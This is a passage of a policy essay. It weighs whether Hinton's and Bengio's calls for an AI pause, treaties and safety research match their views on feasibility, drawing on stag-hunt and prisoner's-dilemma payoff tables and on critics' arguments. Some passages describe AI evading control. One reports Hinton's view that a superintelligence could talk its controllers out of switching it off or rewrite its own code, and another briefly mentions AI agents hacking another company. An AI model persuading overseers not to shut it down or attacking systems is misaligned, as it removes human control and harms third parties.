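If no agreement comes, the project's main attraction is that a company could install a guardrail without asking its rivals, and would give up much less than it would by pausing. But somebody has to build the system first. *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80000_Hours, 2026) reports that LawZero had raised about 35 million dollars by the spring of 2026, and that a model on the scale of the leading companies' would cost billions. At the time, LawZero hoped to reach hundreds of millions with government support, which would still pay for only part of such a model. Critics say the system may arrive too late to matter. Bengio replied that with stakes this high it would be irrational not to try, which supports funding the work but doesn't address whether it will be ready in time.

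A safe method also would not stop people who don't want to use it. Bengio acknowledged that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail. He also told Fortune (2026) that a safe system could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons". He now thinks a worldwide dictatorship built with AI is probably more likely than an accidental loss of control. Without an agreement, then, Scientist AI would mainly protect against accidents at companies that chose to install it.

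A formula from his 2023 FAQ helps to show how the technical work and the treaties fit together. He asked experts to estimate four probabilities, assuming no relevant change in regulation:

- A: within ten years people know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
- B: if so, somebody deliberately tells it to do something catastrophic.
- C: if A holds, somebody's instructions leave it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
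- D: if B or C happens, existing defences prevent a catastrophe.

The risk is then roughly A × [1 − (1 − B) × (1 − C)] × (1 − D). With invented values of 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8 for A, B, C and D, the middle term is 0.7 and the risk is 7 per cent. A treaty that kept such systems out of most people's hands might halve the middle term, cutting the risk to 3.5 per cent. Better defences that raised D from 0.8 to 0.9 would cut the risk by the same amount without a treaty. Both together would cut it to 1.75 per cent.

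The arithmetic overstates the benefit of pursuing both a treaty and a new safety method, because the two efforts could easily fail together. Competition makes a treaty hard to reach and leaves companies little time for a new safety method. Bengio told Wiblin that the leading companies have the money to try his approach but are too busy keeping up with one another to focus on it.

Guardrails that only partly succeed could even make a pause harder to agree on. With the scores used earlier for the United States and China, each country does best by matching the other when the chance of a takeover is 10 per cent. If guardrails cut that chance to 5 per cent, each country scores 0.45 instead of −0.1 when both continue. But continuing while the other pauses is now worth 3.3, more than the 3 from a joint pause, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

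### Whether the hedge is a concession

Bengio works urgently on controlling AI partly because he does not expect people to coordinate perfectly. In his July 2024 essay, he wrote that if they did, they would not absolutely have to solve the control problem, because they could simply agree not to run dangerous experiments anywhere. His other reason is that he thinks the largest benefits of AI depend on solving both problems.

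He also adjusts the technical work to what companies will accept. LawZero is building the guardrail first partly because, as he told 80,000 Hours, an add-on to existing systems is "much more likely to be adopted" than a new way of training them. He and his co-authors had already recommended guardrails in case society "chooses to go ahead" with human-level agents despite the risks. Bengio considers feasibility when choosing which safety tool to build first, but not when deciding whether to ask for a treaty.

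Bengio hopes the technical work will also make regulation more feasible. He told Wiblin that if somebody can demonstrate an AI system that is both capable and safe, governments will find it easier to require proof of safety from everyone. That would ease the problem with his December 2023 plan by giving companies a way to pass the test. He also expects safer AI to give a coalition of middle-sized countries bargaining power. In October 2025, he again called for both safe design and a stronger say for the public. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* quoted this comment, which accompanied his signature on the superintelligence statement.

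A scientist who keeps calling for halts that nobody observes may lose credibility with officials, and may have less influence when a more realistic measure comes up. Bengio's replies address futility and the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, but not this risk to credibility. He answered the complaint about distraction in 2023 by pointing out that the publicity had sped up political discussion of AI regulation in general.

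He probably limited the damage by saying beforehand that the hope was slim and that six months would not be enough, so nobody could accuse him of a failed prediction when the laboratories carried on. This candour may also make a request easier to refuse, since politicians have little reason to fight for a measure that its own supporters expect to fail. He did not visibly lose access after the 2023 letter. Within nine months he had given written testimony to a Senate subcommittee and advised the Senate's AI forum, and he went on to chair the international report. But officials can invite a scientist and still ignore his advice, and the press may also tire of repeated appeals. BetaKit began its story on the 2025 statement by reporting that he and Hinton had signed "yet another open letter".

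## The charge of defeatism from supporters of a pause

Some supporters of a pause think that every expert who fears extinction should ask for one, as Bengio did, however poor its prospects. They argue that if the danger is as grave as the expert says, the expert should state what would remove it and let politicians work out what they can agree on. A doctor who thinks a patient will die unless he stops drinking should tell him to stop, even if she doubts that he will. If she only advises him to drink less, he may decide that he isn't very ill.

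Eliezer Yudkowsky made this case in 2023, when he called for a worldwide ban. He wrote that people hearing about the danger for the first time deserve an honest account of what it would take to avert it. He thought politicians would agree to a ban only if they understood that their own children would die if they did what was politically easy. On this view, an expert who asks for less withholds information that might change politicians' minds.

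Another campaigner extended the charge to AI safety advocates who privately want a halt but don't publicly call for one. The campaigner argued that their silence makes it harder for everyone else to speak. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, asked his guests to support an "off-button policy" for AI. He said the tools for it probably won't be available for long, "but I still think we should try it".

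None of these critics attacked Hinton by name. Yudkowsky addressed politicians and the public, the campaigner addressed fellow advocates, and Shapira criticised the companies that build advanced AI. But the charge of defeatism fits what Hinton said in May 2023. In the week he called a pause "utterly unrealistic", Fortune quoted him telling a conference audience, "I'm not sure there is a solution." A critic could answer that thousands of people had just signed a letter proposing one. The charge fits him much less well after October 2025, when he signed the call to prohibit superintelligence.

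Even in 2023, the charge of defeatism was only partly fair. Hinton had told the same audience that stopping might be quite sensible, so he did not hide what he thought would reduce the danger. A six-month pause would not have removed that danger, so to meet the critics' standard he would have had to call for a lasting halt, which very few of his colleagues were doing.

### Whether infeasibility was shown or assumed

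Supporters of a pause complain that people who call it impossible seldom show that it is. The two sides argued about this in a 2023 online debate, hosted by Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism and summarised in Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought*. Nora Belrose argued there that a pause would backfire, and she also thought a global one highly unlikely. A commenter replied that she had simply assumed that countries could not control dangerous AI the way they control arms. She said she had given arguments for that claim.

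One sceptic offered to bet up to $1,000 that nobody could name a powerful and profitable technology that countries had effectively banned in the past 150 years. David Manheim, who supported a moratorium, suggested ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning. Neither is a close match, since manufacturers could replace the chemicals and armies had little use for cloning. The participants also drew opposite lessons from nuclear weapons. Gerald Monroe pointed out that many countries had built them, while Manheim cited arms treaties and the countries that might have built them without international cooperation.

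Manheim later conceded that the nuclear comparison had persuaded him that a full moratorium would be harder to get than he had argued. He still rejected the claim that it would take a series of extremely improbable events. His concession is some evidence that pessimism like Hinton's can withstand objections from a well-informed opponent. But "harder than I thought" is a much weaker claim than "utterly unrealistic", and Hinton gave little evidence for the stronger one.

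### Objections to a pause that nobody proposed

Alexander's dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is about a different complaint. A supporter proposes that the United States and China negotiate a pause that each can monitor. The opponent replies that China would race ahead while America paused alone. The supporter keeps explaining that both would pause, gets the same reply, and eventually gives up.

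Alexander argues that almost nobody wants America to pause alone. He quotes the campaign group PauseAI, which asks for a treaty that China would also have to sign. He also quotes Yudkowsky's book, in which the goal is for enough major powers to say they are willing to stop that none would fall behind by stopping. David Krueger, who spoke at a recent round of protests for a pause, set out three steps. Company leaders would agree to pause if the others did, then the United States and China would do the same, and then the rest of the world would join.

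The supporter in the dialogue would welcome better objections, ones that address the mutual pause supporters propose. For example, opponents could argue that China might refuse, or sign and cheat, or that the world might lose too many of AI's benefits. Manheim thought that many opponents in the 2023 debate were similarly arguing against something supporters had not suggested.

Hinton's remarks about China invite this complaint, because they describe an American pause, but his doubts about verification do not.

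Opponents also have a fair answer to Alexander. Belrose said that supporters could not assume a first, partial pause would grow into a global one just because they intended it to. She expected governments either to pause with too few partners or to back down. Someone can understand the proposal and still predict that a campaign for a mutual pause will end in a unilateral one. But they should explain how that would happen, since a government could make its own pause conditional on the other side's, as Krueger suggests.

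### Pessimism that makes itself true

The most serious version of the charge is that an expert who says agreement is impossible helps to make it so. Game theorists can express this with the stag hunt, also called the assurance game. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone. Both would prefer to share the stag, but a hunter who waits for it while the other chases hares goes hungry. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019), a paper on cooperation among artificial agents, distinguishes the stag hunt, where players fail to cooperate only because they fear that the others won't, from the prisoner's dilemma, where greed also tempts them.

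Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, because it could lead to war, loss of control or the end of democracy even in the winning country. In their example, each country scores 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. (Their table prints the two countries' scores in the reverse of the usual order.)

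How much trust restraint requires depends on the payoffs. Let *a* be what a country gains by choosing restraint over racing when its rival also shows restraint, and *b* what it loses by that choice when its rival races. Restraint is the better choice if the chance that the rival will show restraint is above *b* / (*a* + *b*). In this example, *a* = 10 − 2 = 8 and *b* = 1 − 0 = 1, so the threshold is one in nine, or about 11 per cent. A government could therefore do better by holding back even if it thought its rival very likely to cheat.

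The scores used earlier for the United States and China give a much less comfortable answer:

| Scores | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 11% |
| Earlier example, 10% chance of takeover | 3 | 2.6 | −1 | −0.1 | 69% |
| Earlier example, 20% chance of takeover | 3 | 1.2 | −2 | −1.2 | 31% |

Suppose American officials put the chance of a takeover at 10 per cent, and think there is a 75 per cent chance that China would keep to a joint pause. That is above the 69 per cent they need, so they prefer to pause. Then a scientist they trust tells them the chance that China would comply is only 10 per cent. If they give the scientist's opinion a tenth of the weight, their estimate falls to 0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × 10, or 68.5 per cent, and they now do slightly better by racing.

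If Chinese officials learn that Washington no longer thinks a pause worthwhile, they will expect the US to keep developing AI, and their best choice is then to do the same. So a fall of 6.5 percentage points in one government's estimate could end a pause that both governments wanted. A pause is more fragile when more countries are involved. If a country has four rivals, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of complying, the chance that all four comply is about 66 per cent, which is also below the threshold.

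But the example works only because trust started just above the threshold. Officials who began at 40 per cent would have raced anyway, and those who began at 95 per cent would still pause. With Katzke and Futerman's scores, those who began at 75 per cent would have to abandon their own view almost completely before racing became the better choice.

The game may also not be a stag hunt at all. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out when it is. In their model a country that races accepts a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, and the crucial quantity is how bad each country thinks a catastrophe would be, as a multiple of the value of winning safely. Take two evenly matched countries, a race in which the winner takes everything, and fairly little uncertainty about who would win. Their formulas then give three ranges:

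- Below about 1.6, each country races whatever it expects the other to do.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause.
- Above about 8.9, each pauses even if the other races.

Pessimism can be self-fulfilling only in the middle range. Below that range pessimists are right anyway, and above it they are wrong but do no harm. When one country is well ahead, there can be a fourth case, in which the leader pauses and the country behind races to overtake it. More trust would not help there either.

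It is hard to say which range real governments are in. Human extinction sounds far more than nine times as bad as winning is good, yet no leading government has paused alone. Perhaps governments think the risk is much lower than 15 per cent, or value winning very highly. The model is an unreviewed preprint, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the calls for a pause and a prohibition. Its formulas still help show what each side has to assume.

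### Evidence that talk of rivalry reduces cooperation

A stag hunt shows that pessimism could be self-fulfilling, but there is little evidence that it is in practice. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that American talk of a race could provoke China into one. They think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. In the United States, by contrast, a congressional commission in 2024 proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project, and President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Their case rests on reasoning about past arms races, not on an experiment. Leonard Dung is also an author of the game-theory preprint, so the two papers are not fully independent.

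Hinton repeated, with a scientist's authority, the premise that China would carry on developing AI. People who want America to win the AI race use the same premise, though Hinton was not urging that.

A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), points to more direct evidence. In it, Lorenzo Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, complained about how Dario Amodei had described China while asking for cooperation with it. Falcucci cited a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public more resistant to cooperating against shared threats. He did not name the study or give its design or figures, so readers cannot tell from the letter how large the effect was. He also acknowledged that the study concerned the public, not the leaders who make the decisions.

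Hostility is also different from pessimism, since a person can think China dangerous and still expect it to keep a treaty, or think well of China and expect both countries to cheat. In a direct test, researchers would tell some randomly chosen people that an eminent scientist thinks the other side will never stop, tell others nothing, and compare how likely each group thinks an agreement is and whether they want their government to seek one.

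Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which about 60 per cent of Americans supported the six-month pause, and 64 per cent, in a survey published in 2025, wanted no superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe. So prominent pessimism about a pause did not prevent wide support for restraint. But that support does not show whether people expect the other country to refuse restraint, and in a stag hunt that expectation decides the outcome.

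Campaigners try to raise expectations in the meantime. PauseAI (2026) told supporters that a pause was more likely than they might think, and cited Demis Hassabis, who had refused to sign the 2023 letter, as having said that he would support one. If other chief executives said publicly that they would stop when their rivals did, each would have more reason to believe the rest. Promises are easy to make, however, and *The Manhattan Trap* puts more hope in verification. It argues that satellites and other national surveillance could easily spot the huge data centres that such a project needs, and that inspectors and whistleblowers could help. If so, monitoring would build much more trust than optimistic remarks from scientists.

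### How a partial pause could do harm

An expert who creates too much hope can also do damage. Suppose the true chance that China would comply is 50 per cent, but enthusiastic scientists persuade Washington that it is 75 per cent. With the 10 per cent scores in the table, that estimate would lead Washington to pause. At the true chance, however, pausing has an expected score of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1, or 1, while racing has a higher one of 0.5 × 2.6 − 0.5 × 0.1, or 1.25. The charge of defeatism is therefore a reason for experts not to understate the prospects of a treaty, but it doesn't justify overstating them.

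Participants in the 2023 debate described several ways a partial pause could leave the world less safe. According to Alexander's summary, none of them argued for the simple six-month pause, although many had signed the letter. Most people expected developers to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so the pause might have changed nothing. If it did delay them, chips would keep improving, and developers would use the accumulated computing power all at once when the pause ended. The sudden jump in capability would give researchers less chance to find faults in weaker systems first. The companies most worried about safety would also be the most likely to obey the pause, and would lose ground to the others.

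Belrose added that researchers with little interest in safety would move to laboratories in countries that had not paused, or work for them remotely. Governments outside the pause would invest more to get ahead. Governments that had paused would come under pressure to lift the pause quickly as the others caught up, and might be tempted to go to war to stop them.

These are predictions, and most of them describe a pause that important countries or companies ignore. They are much weaker as objections to the mutual pause that Alexander's supporter wants. The jump in computing power is an exception, because it could also follow a mutual pause if the countries involved lifted all their restrictions at once. Manheim's answer was to use the pause to set up a regulator that would approve new systems one by one, so that the restrictions would not all end together.

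Some participants preferred a "surgical" pause, which the leading developers would save until just before AI became dangerous. If Western companies were two years ahead of China, they could stop for slightly less than two years and still be first. During the pause, safety researchers could study the most advanced systems. But nobody knows how close dangerous AI is or exactly how large the lead is, and misjudging either could waste the pause or lose the race.

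Belrose opposed even a successful global pause because she thought enforcing it might require a world government powerful enough to become a tyranny. Alexander thought this unlikely. In his view, treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or because the treaties don't work. Manheim thought most treaties do some good even when they fall short of their aims.

The risk of a partial pause is a reasonable defence of an expert who will not sign a general call to stop. Scientists can ask for a mutual pause, but they can't control whether a government adopts that or only a pause at home, which is easier to arrange than a treaty. This was not the reason Hinton gave in 2023, though.

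### How much one scientist's words can change

Hinton's pessimism probably did little to change what governments expect of one another. Governments have diplomats and intelligence agencies to tell them what a rival is likely to do, and they have much more reason to listen to Hinton about the danger of AI.

Hinton's warnings about the danger may also have made a pause easier to reach. In the table, officials who raise their estimate of a takeover from 10 to 20 per cent need only 31 per cent trust in their rival to prefer a joint pause, down from 69 per cent. If he also persuaded them that the prospects for coordination were poor, and their trust fell from 75 to 68.5 per cent, they would still prefer a joint pause by a wide margin. The calculation assumes that both governments believe the warning. Governments that think a takeover very unlikely still face the prisoner's dilemma, where trust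 makes no difference.

Defenders of Hinton's approach also say that an expert has limited credibility and should save it for requests that can succeed. In October 2025 Axios reported that AI "doomers" had lost their foothold with American policymakers, though they remained heavily involved in the global debate. Bold requests may have contributed to this loss, but the Trump administration's enthusiasm for AI would explain much of it, since that enthusiasm also left safety advocates who asked for less with little influence.

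Hinton would have lost little credibility by saying that governments ought to negotiate a verifiable halt and that he doubted they would. He came close to saying this at the conference in May 2023, before he told television viewers that stopping would be a big mistake.

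## The charge of inconsistency from sceptics and supporters of faster development

Supporters of a pause take Hinton's fears seriously and complain that he asked for too little. People who doubt the danger can argue that someone who really thought AI had a 10 to 20 per cent chance of killing everyone would demand that developers stop. Because Hinton didn't, at least in 2023, they can suggest that he may never have believed the estimate.

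### Whether a sincere believer would demand a stop

PC Gamer's *AI industry begs someone to please stop the AI industry* came close to this argument after the extinction statement appeared in May 2023. It asked why the signatories didn't "just stop" if they seriously thought their work threatened humanity. The question applies poorly to Hinton and Bengio, who headed the list, because Bengio had signed a call to stop two months earlier and Hinton had just left Google.

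Critics who allege insincerity mostly have company heads in mind. The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split* reports Yann LeCun's complaint that Dario Amodei of Anthropic is a "doomer" who still works on human-level AI. LeCun concluded that Amodei was "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt", or had a superiority complex. In October 2023, according to DailyAI, he accused Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of "massive corporate lobbying", but said only that his fellow prizewinners Hinton and Bengio were giving the lobbyists ammunition, which a person can do in good faith.

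Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, went further that month and said that Big Tech was "lying" about some of the risks. According to VentureBeat, LeCun replied that lying was "a big word that I haven't used" and that some technology leaders were genuinely worried. He thinks Hinton is mistaken about the technology. In a 2026 podcast interview, Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm*, he argued that language models cannot plan or predict the consequences of their actions.

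The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen also pointed to conduct. In a June 2023 essay for his firm, a16z, he told readers to "watch their actions, not their words" when people who build and fund AI warn about it. He suspected them of vanity, and quoted John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer that some people "confess guilt to claim credit for the sin". That suspicion is weaker against Hinton, even though he has said that he regrets his life's work, because he had stopped building AI by then and his Turing Award had already given him credit for it.

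Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, called the extinction statement "a wall of shame", a criticism of everyone who signed it, including Hinton and Bengio. She said in a tweet quoted by Goudarzi (2023) that "AI bros" were pointing at a monster to distract people from data theft, energy use and bias. Three years later, she again accused AI companies of "unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). The newsletter Disconnect singled out Hinton for making claims that could distract people from AI's real consequences.

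Bender objects to people talking about extinction at all, so she would not have thought better of Hinton if he had demanded a stop. She and Alex Hanna used their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, to criticise Senator Bernie Sanders for holding an event on AI's existential threat and the need for international cooperation. Ryan Calo, a law professor at Bender's university, accepted that many of the signatories were sincere but asked how plausible their belief was.

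So none of these critics argues that Hinton's estimate must be insincere because he did not ask for a pause. The argument is still worth testing, because the usual reply, that nobody has to demand what they expect to fail, is incomplete. If Hinton believes his estimate, the stakes are so high that even a minute chance of success would justify signing a letter. If the risk of extinction is 15 per cent, a pause that cut it by a tenth would lower it by 1.5 percentage points. If Hinton's signature raised the chance of such a pause by only one in 10,000, it would save 12,000 of the world's 8 billion people on average.

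Only a comparably large loss could outweigh that, such as harm to a better remedy. Suppose that Hinton's campaign for safety research raises the chance of a big research programme by one in 1,000, and that the programme would also cut the risk by a tenth. The campaign would then save 120,000 lives on average. If calling for a pause made officials take him less seriously and reduced the campaign's effect by more than a tenth, he would do better not to call for one. The same is true if the risk is 1.5 per cent, because both totals shrink tenfold. A person's choice between two remedies for the same danger is therefore very weak evidence of how serious they think it is.

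Hinton did not give this reason in 2023. That May, according to MIT Sloan, he said he had no "simple solution" to push, though he wished he did. Someone who was worried but saw no remedy he believed in might well say that. His later actions are better evidence. He gave his 10 to 20 per cent estimate in December 2024, repeated it in April 2025, and signed the call to prohibit superintelligence that October. If his earlier refusal showed that he did not believe the estimate, he must have come to believe it later without changing it.

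Hinton's departure from Google is weaker evidence of sincerity than it looks, because he told Zhao (2025) that he had always planned to retire at 75 and had only timed the announcement so that he could speak freely. He was still a Google employee when the pause letter appeared, which may have made signing it awkward, but he kept rejecting a pause after he left.

There is a better case for doubting the precision of Hinton's estimate than for doubting his sincerity. In an interview summarised in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he put the chance of catastrophic harm at 20 per cent within 20 years, but added that such numbers "are all just gut feelings".

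Company heads are in a different position because they have AI development of their own to stop. Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, and Altman agreed. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, told them to go ahead and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", and suggested that they feared lawsuits. A company head can answer that a rival would build the same system, which is a reasonable answer about an eventual AI takeover but a poor one about accidents with the company's own models. That summer, for example, OpenAI's agents hacked another company, and OpenAI did not need Anthropic's consent to prevent it.

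It is also convenient for any developer to believe that somebody else would build the technology if they didn't. Hinton applied this reasoning to his own past when he told the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". Fortune quoted the remark in May 2023, the same month he was telling interviewers that China would carry on if America stopped.

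### Whether competition defeats his other remedies too

Critics can make a more damaging argument while accepting that Hinton is sincere. If rivalry makes a pause impossible, it should also block any other measure that slows competitors or raises their expenses, and several of the measures Hinton asked for do. He would then be applying his pessimism about coordination only to the remedy he did not want.

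The premise is hard to dispute. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* says that companies will be reluctant to limit their models' performance for safety because they fear losing ground. It cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

The table compares Hinton's early requests with the pause he rejected.

| Remedy | What a participant gives up | Effect if rivals refuse | Can rivals check? |
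|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists share ways of controlling AI | Little | Still useful | Hardly matters |
| A third or more of resources for safety | Speed | Some | With difficulty |
| No release of the largest models' weights | Users and influence | Little | Easily |
| A treaty against battlefield robots | Military advantage | Little | With difficulty |
| A six-month pause | Six months | Little | With difficulty |

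In the spring of 2023, Hinton applied the competition argument fairly evenly. He was pessimistic about nearly every remedy except sharing methods, which needs the least cooperation. PC Gamer recalled that he had doubted government regulation for much the same reasons he doubted a pause.

In October 2023 he and Bengio joined 22 other experts in proposing that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. If a company now spends 5 per cent on safety and its progress is proportional to the rest of the budget, raising the safety share to a third would slow it by about 30 per cent. After 20 months it would be as far behind as if it had paused alone for six months, and the gap would keep growing.

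This somewhat overstates how much safety spending would slow a company down. Progress depends on ideas as well as money, and some safety work improves the product, such as by making it follow instructions more reliably. Any amount of safety spending also does some good, while a company that pauses alone may achieve nothing if a rival does the same work. Hinton can therefore consistently ask for more safety research and reject a pause. It is less clear why he should expect companies to agree to devote a third of their resources to safety.

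Limits on open release fit his argument less well, because Chinese companies have a strong reason to publish their models. *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) reports that people downloaded Qwen, a Chinese open model, three billion times in six months. If American companies kept their models closed, developers elsewhere could build on Chinese ones.

Hinton's best objection to a pause, that compliance would be hard to verify, does not apply to a rule against publishing models, since nobody can publish a model in secret. But detecting a rival's violation doesn't help much once thousands of people have copies of the model. The rule would still do some good if American models were the most capable, because it would keep the most dangerous ones out of circulation for a while.

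His call for a treaty on battlefield robots is the clearest exception to his pessimism, since he made it after saying that agreement would be very hard.

*Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* quotes Hinton calling the idea that regulation slows companies at all "nonsense", because progress is the accelerator and regulation is "the steering wheel". The comparison suits rules about what companies build, but not the drug-style approval he also wants, because a regulator who can refuse to approve a model can slow companies as well as steer them.

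Hinton's best answer to this charge is that countries can share safety methods without giving up a lead in AI. In Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*, an interview from a Shanghai conference in July 2025, he said that any country that found a good way to prevent a takeover would be "very happy to share it", because no country wants AI to take over. Pandaily's *AI ‘Godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025* adds that countries might be reluctant to share whatever makes AI more intelligent.

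This explains why a country would share a method it already had, but not why it would pay to discover one. Suppose a method costs 5 to discover and is worth 4 to the United States and 4 to China. Neither country would pay for it alone, so the two governments would have to agree to split the cost, which would leave them with a combined gain of 3. The easier methods are to share, the more each country is tempted to wait for the other to discover them.

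An agreement to split the costs should be much easier to reach than a pause. If China failed to pay its half, the United States would lose some money, but it would not have stopped building AI in the meantime. Hinton's proposal for an international network of safety institutes also helps his case, because the cost would no longer fall on the companies in the race. This defence does not cover the limits on open release or the robot treaty, which ask rivals to give up something they want. His only good reply on those two is that a person may ask for things he doesn't expect to get, but that would have been equally true of the pause.

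### From "rivals will not stop" to "go faster"

Others share Hinton's premise about rivals but conclude that America should speed up. Vinod Khosla, whose venture capital firm was an early investor in OpenAI, said in May 2023 that "we need to win this race", and that democracy and freedom of speech were at stake. Prakash (2023), in *A top venture capitalist says China’s ability to take risks*, also reports that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, opposed a six-month pause because "it will simply benefit China", though he wanted people to meet at once to discuss guardrails. The premise about China gives a country a reason not to stop alone, but it does not by itself lead to Khosla's conclusion, because a country that continues development can still choose how fast to go.

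Andreessen went furthest. He called Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI and wanted the West to drive the technology into its economy "as fast and hard as we possibly can".

Objectors to Amodei's slowdown proposal made similar arguments in September 2026. Trump told reporters that America was leading China and that he wanted "to keep it that way", WYSO reported. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that Congress would lose the race to China if it rushed to regulate. Leavy called slowing down "an act of painful self-sabotage". He argued that a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open model that everyone else builds on, and that Amodei's plan threatens both. The two routes conflict, however, because an American company that publishes its best model also gives it to China.

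Anyone who concludes that America should go faster must also believe that losing the race is worse than the extra risk of losing control. For example, if a careful approach carries a 10 per cent chance of an AI takeover, and the United States wins 60 per cent of the time when people stay in control, China wins in 36 per cent of all cases. If racing raises the chance of a takeover to 15 per cent, and America's share of the remaining cases to 80 per cent, China wins in 17 per cent.

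Racing has cut the chance of a Chinese victory by 19 percentage points and raised the chance of a takeover by 5. That is worth it only if a Chinese victory is more than 5/19, or about a quarter, as bad as a takeover. If a takeover would kill everyone, a Chinese victory would have to be at least as bad as the deaths of about two billion people. Someone who feared a permanent worldwide dictatorship might accept that comparison, but they would need to argue for it.

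Most of these objectors avoid the comparison by denying that a takeover could happen. If racing does not raise that risk, any preference for an American victory is enough to justify it. Andreessen wrote that AI will not come alive "any more than your toaster will". In The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Trump calls the fears "a hoax" and says that robots will not take over the world. He was speaking by telephone to Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who also thinks people exaggerate the risks. Huang sells the chips and Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, so they have at least as much of a financial interest as the safety researchers whom Andreessen calls "paid to be doomers". Hinton can share these objectors' view of China and still reject their conclusion, because he disagrees with them about how severe the risk is.

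Trump also said that winning would itself help to address the risks, according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). Somebody who fears a takeover could accept this claim, which could be true if an American developer would be more careful than a Chinese one. Khosla's remark that China can "take many more risks, make many more errors" supports that assumption, although he was describing a competitive advantage.

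But a lead reduces the danger only if the leading country uses some of it to be careful. If American companies always go as fast as they can, being ahead of China just means they reach the dangerous systems first. Amodei's own proposal combines a slower pace for American companies with strict limits on AI chip exports, which could preserve some of their lead.

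## Whether the proposals have followed judgements of feasibility

In 2023 Hinton refused to back a pause, largely because he thought rivals would carry on. By September 2026 he was telling reporters that developers had to slow down. If his proposals depend on what he thinks people can agree on, he should have become more hopeful about agreement between those dates. He should instead have come to think the danger more likely or nearer if his proposals depend on how serious he thinks it is.

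He started out very pessimistic. "I don't think there's any chance whatsoever of getting a pause," he told Lazarus in a 2023 interview for The Spectator, arguing that China would not pause even if the West did. Bengio was also pessimistic that year but called for a pause anyway.

### Chinese officials and maternal instincts

By September 2025 Hinton was speaking more favourably of China. He told the Financial Times that Western governments, especially the American one, regulated AI too little, and that many Chinese officials understood the existential risk better. *AI guru warns superintelligence could endanger humanity; praises China's AI governance* (Chang and Hsiao) reports that he mentioned invitations to Shanghai, where he had discussed the danger. He later told Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that Chinese officials understood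 the risk better because a lot of China's leaders are engineers.

Officials who understand a danger may still take the risk, and those who invite a famous critic to discuss it are probably not typical of their government. Still, China had been his main reason for thinking a pause was hopeless, and he now saw Washington as the main obstacle to cooperation. He told Zhao, "I don't think we'll get it while Trump is in power."

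Replacing one obstacle to a joint pause with another doesn't make the pause more feasible. Under the scores used earlier for the United States and China, a Chinese government that put the chance of a takeover at 10 per cent would pause if it trusted America to pause. But an American government that put the chance at 1 per cent would continue whatever China did. China would expect this and would continue too, because it would score −1 by pausing and −0.1 by continuing.

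Hinton's main proposal in this period was to give AI something like a mother's instincts. He reached it by ruling out other safeguards. He told Zhao that an off-switch would fail because a superintelligence could persuade whoever controlled it not to use it. He was also doubtful about aligning AI with human values, since people's values conflict. He thought developers could make AI less dangerous by choosing its training data more carefully, for instance by leaving out the diaries of serial killers, but that this would not be enough.

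He concluded that people cannot make a much more intelligent system unable to take over, so they must make it not want to. The only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother, which works because evolution made mothers care. An AI that cared about people like this could rewrite its own code to stop caring, but wouldn't choose to, just as most mothers wouldn't choose to stop caring about their children. If one such system went wrong, others would have to restrain it.

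The comparison to a mother describes a goal much better than a method. Maternal instincts evolved over a very long time, and nobody knows what training would have the same effect on a machine. People would also have to give up being in charge, as Hinton acknowledges, since even a loving mother makes decisions for her baby.

Hinton suggested that each country set up a research institute to test safety methods on its own best AI. The institutes would share the methods that worked without revealing how the AI itself worked. This proposal suits a world of rival countries, because Hinton expects them to cooperate against an AI takeover even while they compete over cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. Some European countries, Singapore and South Korea could begin, perhaps with China as an important partner, and the United States could join later.

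Hinton clearly fitted this proposal to what he thought countries would accept, and even left out the government he considered impossible to work with. He also proposed it because he thinks that keeping a superintelligence under control by force would fail even if every country tried it together.

### From the 2025 statement to November 2026

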